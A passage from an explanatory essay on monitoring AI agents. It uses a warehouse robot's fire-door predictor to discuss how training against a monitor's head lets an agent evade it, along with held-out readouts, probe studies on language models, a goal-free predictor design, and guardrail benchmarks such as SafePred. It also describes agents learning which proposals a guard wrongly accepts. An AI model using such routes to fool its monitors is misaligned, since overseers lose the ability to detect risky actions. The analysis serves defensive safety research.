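Before training, a fall in alarms would have been good evidence of fewer open doors. It is weaker evidence after training, because the penalty rewards a fall in alarms whether or not fewer doors are open.

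The risk is greatest when the head shares the robot's trunk. The prediction is then $\hat d=h(f_\phi(s))$, where $f_\phi$ is the trunk and $h$ is the head. If the designers add $\lambda\hat d$ to the loss and let its gradient reach the trunk, training can lower $\hat d$ by changing how the trunk represents an open door while the door stays open. Using the penalty as an ordinary reward removes this direct gradient, but training can still favour behaviour that puts the trunk into states the head scores as safe. A stop-gradient around the head doesn't remove this pressure, because it comes through the robot's choice of actions.

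Continuing to train the head on correct door labels helps correct its predictions. This works only where labels exist, and the designers wanted to use the head in the fifty warehouses that have no sensors to provide them.

Freezing a separate predictor, as in SafeLife, stops training from altering it. But the agent can still drift towards situations where the predictions are wrong, and freezing the predictor prevents those errors from being corrected.

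A *held-out readout* gives the overseer a second prediction. The designers train it on door labels behind a stop-gradient and never use its output in the reward, the blocking rule or the choice between robots. Training therefore doesn't specifically reward the robot for lowering the readout's output, so the readout's errors are less likely to correlate with the robot's behaviour. It may still share the first head's weaknesses, because it reads the same trunk. It also becomes less useful as the designers act on it, because discarding every robot it flags and training again selects for robots it doesn't flag.

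The evidence from language models is fairly encouraging. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that the damage to probes depends on the training method. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, ranked with a probe, kept held-out probes accurate, while adding a probe penalty during training on toxic text still allowed partial evasion. Probes refitted afterwards consistently regained high accuracy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) similarly finds that a newly fitted probe separated harmful from benign examples nearly as well after training as before. Some later layers became harder to monitor, but only when the researchers kept retraining the probe while the model trained against it.

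These results suggest that the information often remains in the trunk even when a readout becomes less reliable. The robot's designers should therefore collect new door labels after penalised training and fit a new readout to them. The door's state may not survive as well as toxicity did, though, because toxic text is a much more familiar concept to a language model than the state of one door is to a robot.

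### A predictor without goals

The designers could also put the prediction in a separate system that doesn't deliver parcels. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe such a design from LawZero. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning the actions available to a system, and try to build a system with a lot of intelligence but few goals or affordances. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another agent's proposed action causes harm.

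The system has two parts. A generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it judges whatever the generator produces. Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out of it:

- *Contextualisation* rewrites the training text so that claims carry their sources. "The fire door was shut at six" becomes "the shift log says that the fire door was shut at six". The estimator then has to infer whether the door really was shut, and a thousand false log entries teach it about the log.
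- *Consequence invariance* means that no training signal depends on what happened in the world because of a prediction. The estimator learns whether its answer was accurate for the question asked, but never whether the answer led to a result that someone preferred.

Predictions that influence their own outcome remain a difficulty. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the estimator what the probability would be if it output a given number. In the example of the workers' shortcut, the probability would be 24% if the estimator output 0% and 30% if it output 30%, so 30% is a consistent forecast. If several forecasts are consistent, the system could pick one by a rule that ignores their consequences. They acknowledge that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. The design is also unfinished, so nobody can yet say whether a capable estimator trained this way would stay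 free of goals.

### Guardrails for computer-using agents

Simpler separate predictors already exist for agents that operate computers. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to vet each action before the agent carries it out. The model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, lists the safety rules that the action would break, and turns these violations into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

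They tested it with GPT-4o as the agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks with hostile instructions or opportunities for careless mistakes, and WASP covers hostile instructions on websites.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: rules followed (%) | OS-Harm: tasks completed (%) | WASP: rules followed (%) | WASP: tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| HarmonyGuard, which judges only the present step | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
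| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

The agent became safer and completed more tasks. On OS-Harm, it used 1.9 times as many tokens and took about three times as long as it did without a guardrail.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from foresight. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve delayed harm, and the agent already followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail, so SafePred's perfect score there is a gain of three tasks. (The completion rate given for these tasks, 35.0%, isn't possible with 44 tasks and equals the overall rate, so it is probably a mistake.) When the guardrails only labelled single actions on WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. This small difference suggests that much of the improvement came from the advice and revised plans. Chen and colleagues say that current benchmarks represent delayed harm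 poorly.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested advice and blocking separately. In one condition, the agent could consult a predictor but was free to ignore its predictions. In another, a gate checked eligible actions and returned the risky ones for revision. The table gives a safety score out of 100 for digital office work and the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

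| Agent | Office: no prediction | Office: advice | Office: blocking | Household: no prediction | Household: advice | Household: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

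Blocking raised the office safety score for all four agents, but in the household tasks it helped only Gemini. It also lowered GLM's office task completion by 8.4 points and Terra's by 4.7, and it multiplied token use by 6.3 in the office tasks and 3.2 in the household tasks. Advice had little consistent effect. In the office tasks, the agents usually changed their action after consulting the predictor, but of the changes that Zhao and colleagues scored, at most a fifth made the action safer.

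They then corrupted the predictions, much as other researchers had tested world-model training with mismatched targets. With Qwen as the agent, replacing the gate's feedback with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Inverting the predictions gave the highest safety score, 90.1, with task completion of 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score alone doesn't show that a guardrail's predictions are good. A test of a guardrail for a warehouse's fire doors should include a control that blocks the same number of passes at random.

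The predictions were also weakest where overseers most need them. Several models missed many more risky actions when they had to predict further ahead. Their overall accuracy could still stay about the same, because most actions are harmless. Even correct forecasts didn't prevent all violations, since later steps in a task still broke rules when a sandbox ran each action first and reported what it did.

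### Knowledge outside the agent

With a separate guard, the delivery reward never trains the network that predicts the door. The robot can't make the guard's internal state less informative, and retraining the robot for a new route doesn't change the guard. One guard can work for a whole fleet of robots, and the designers can test it without running any of them.

The selection problem remains, because a robot that is allowed to keep proposing routes will sometimes find one that the guard wrongly accepts. If the robot trains with the guard in place, it can also learn which proposals get through. The designers can limit the number of proposals and have the system call a person after a long run of refusals.

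The guard also has less information. The robot may detect from the load on its motors that the door has jammed, while the guard gets only a camera image in which the door looks normal. The guard needs its own world model to make up for this, which partly explains the extra computation. Sending the guard all of the robot's sensor data would help, but the guard would still have to work out what the robot may already have inferred.

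A guard can estimate whether the door will stay open, but it has no access to what the robot expected. If the robot jams the door and the guard missed it, the overseer still needs a readout of the robot's own state to tell an accident from a risk that the robot had predicted and ignored. The designers could therefore use a separate guard to block actions and use the robot's door head only for reports, so that no reward or threshold depends on the head's predictions.
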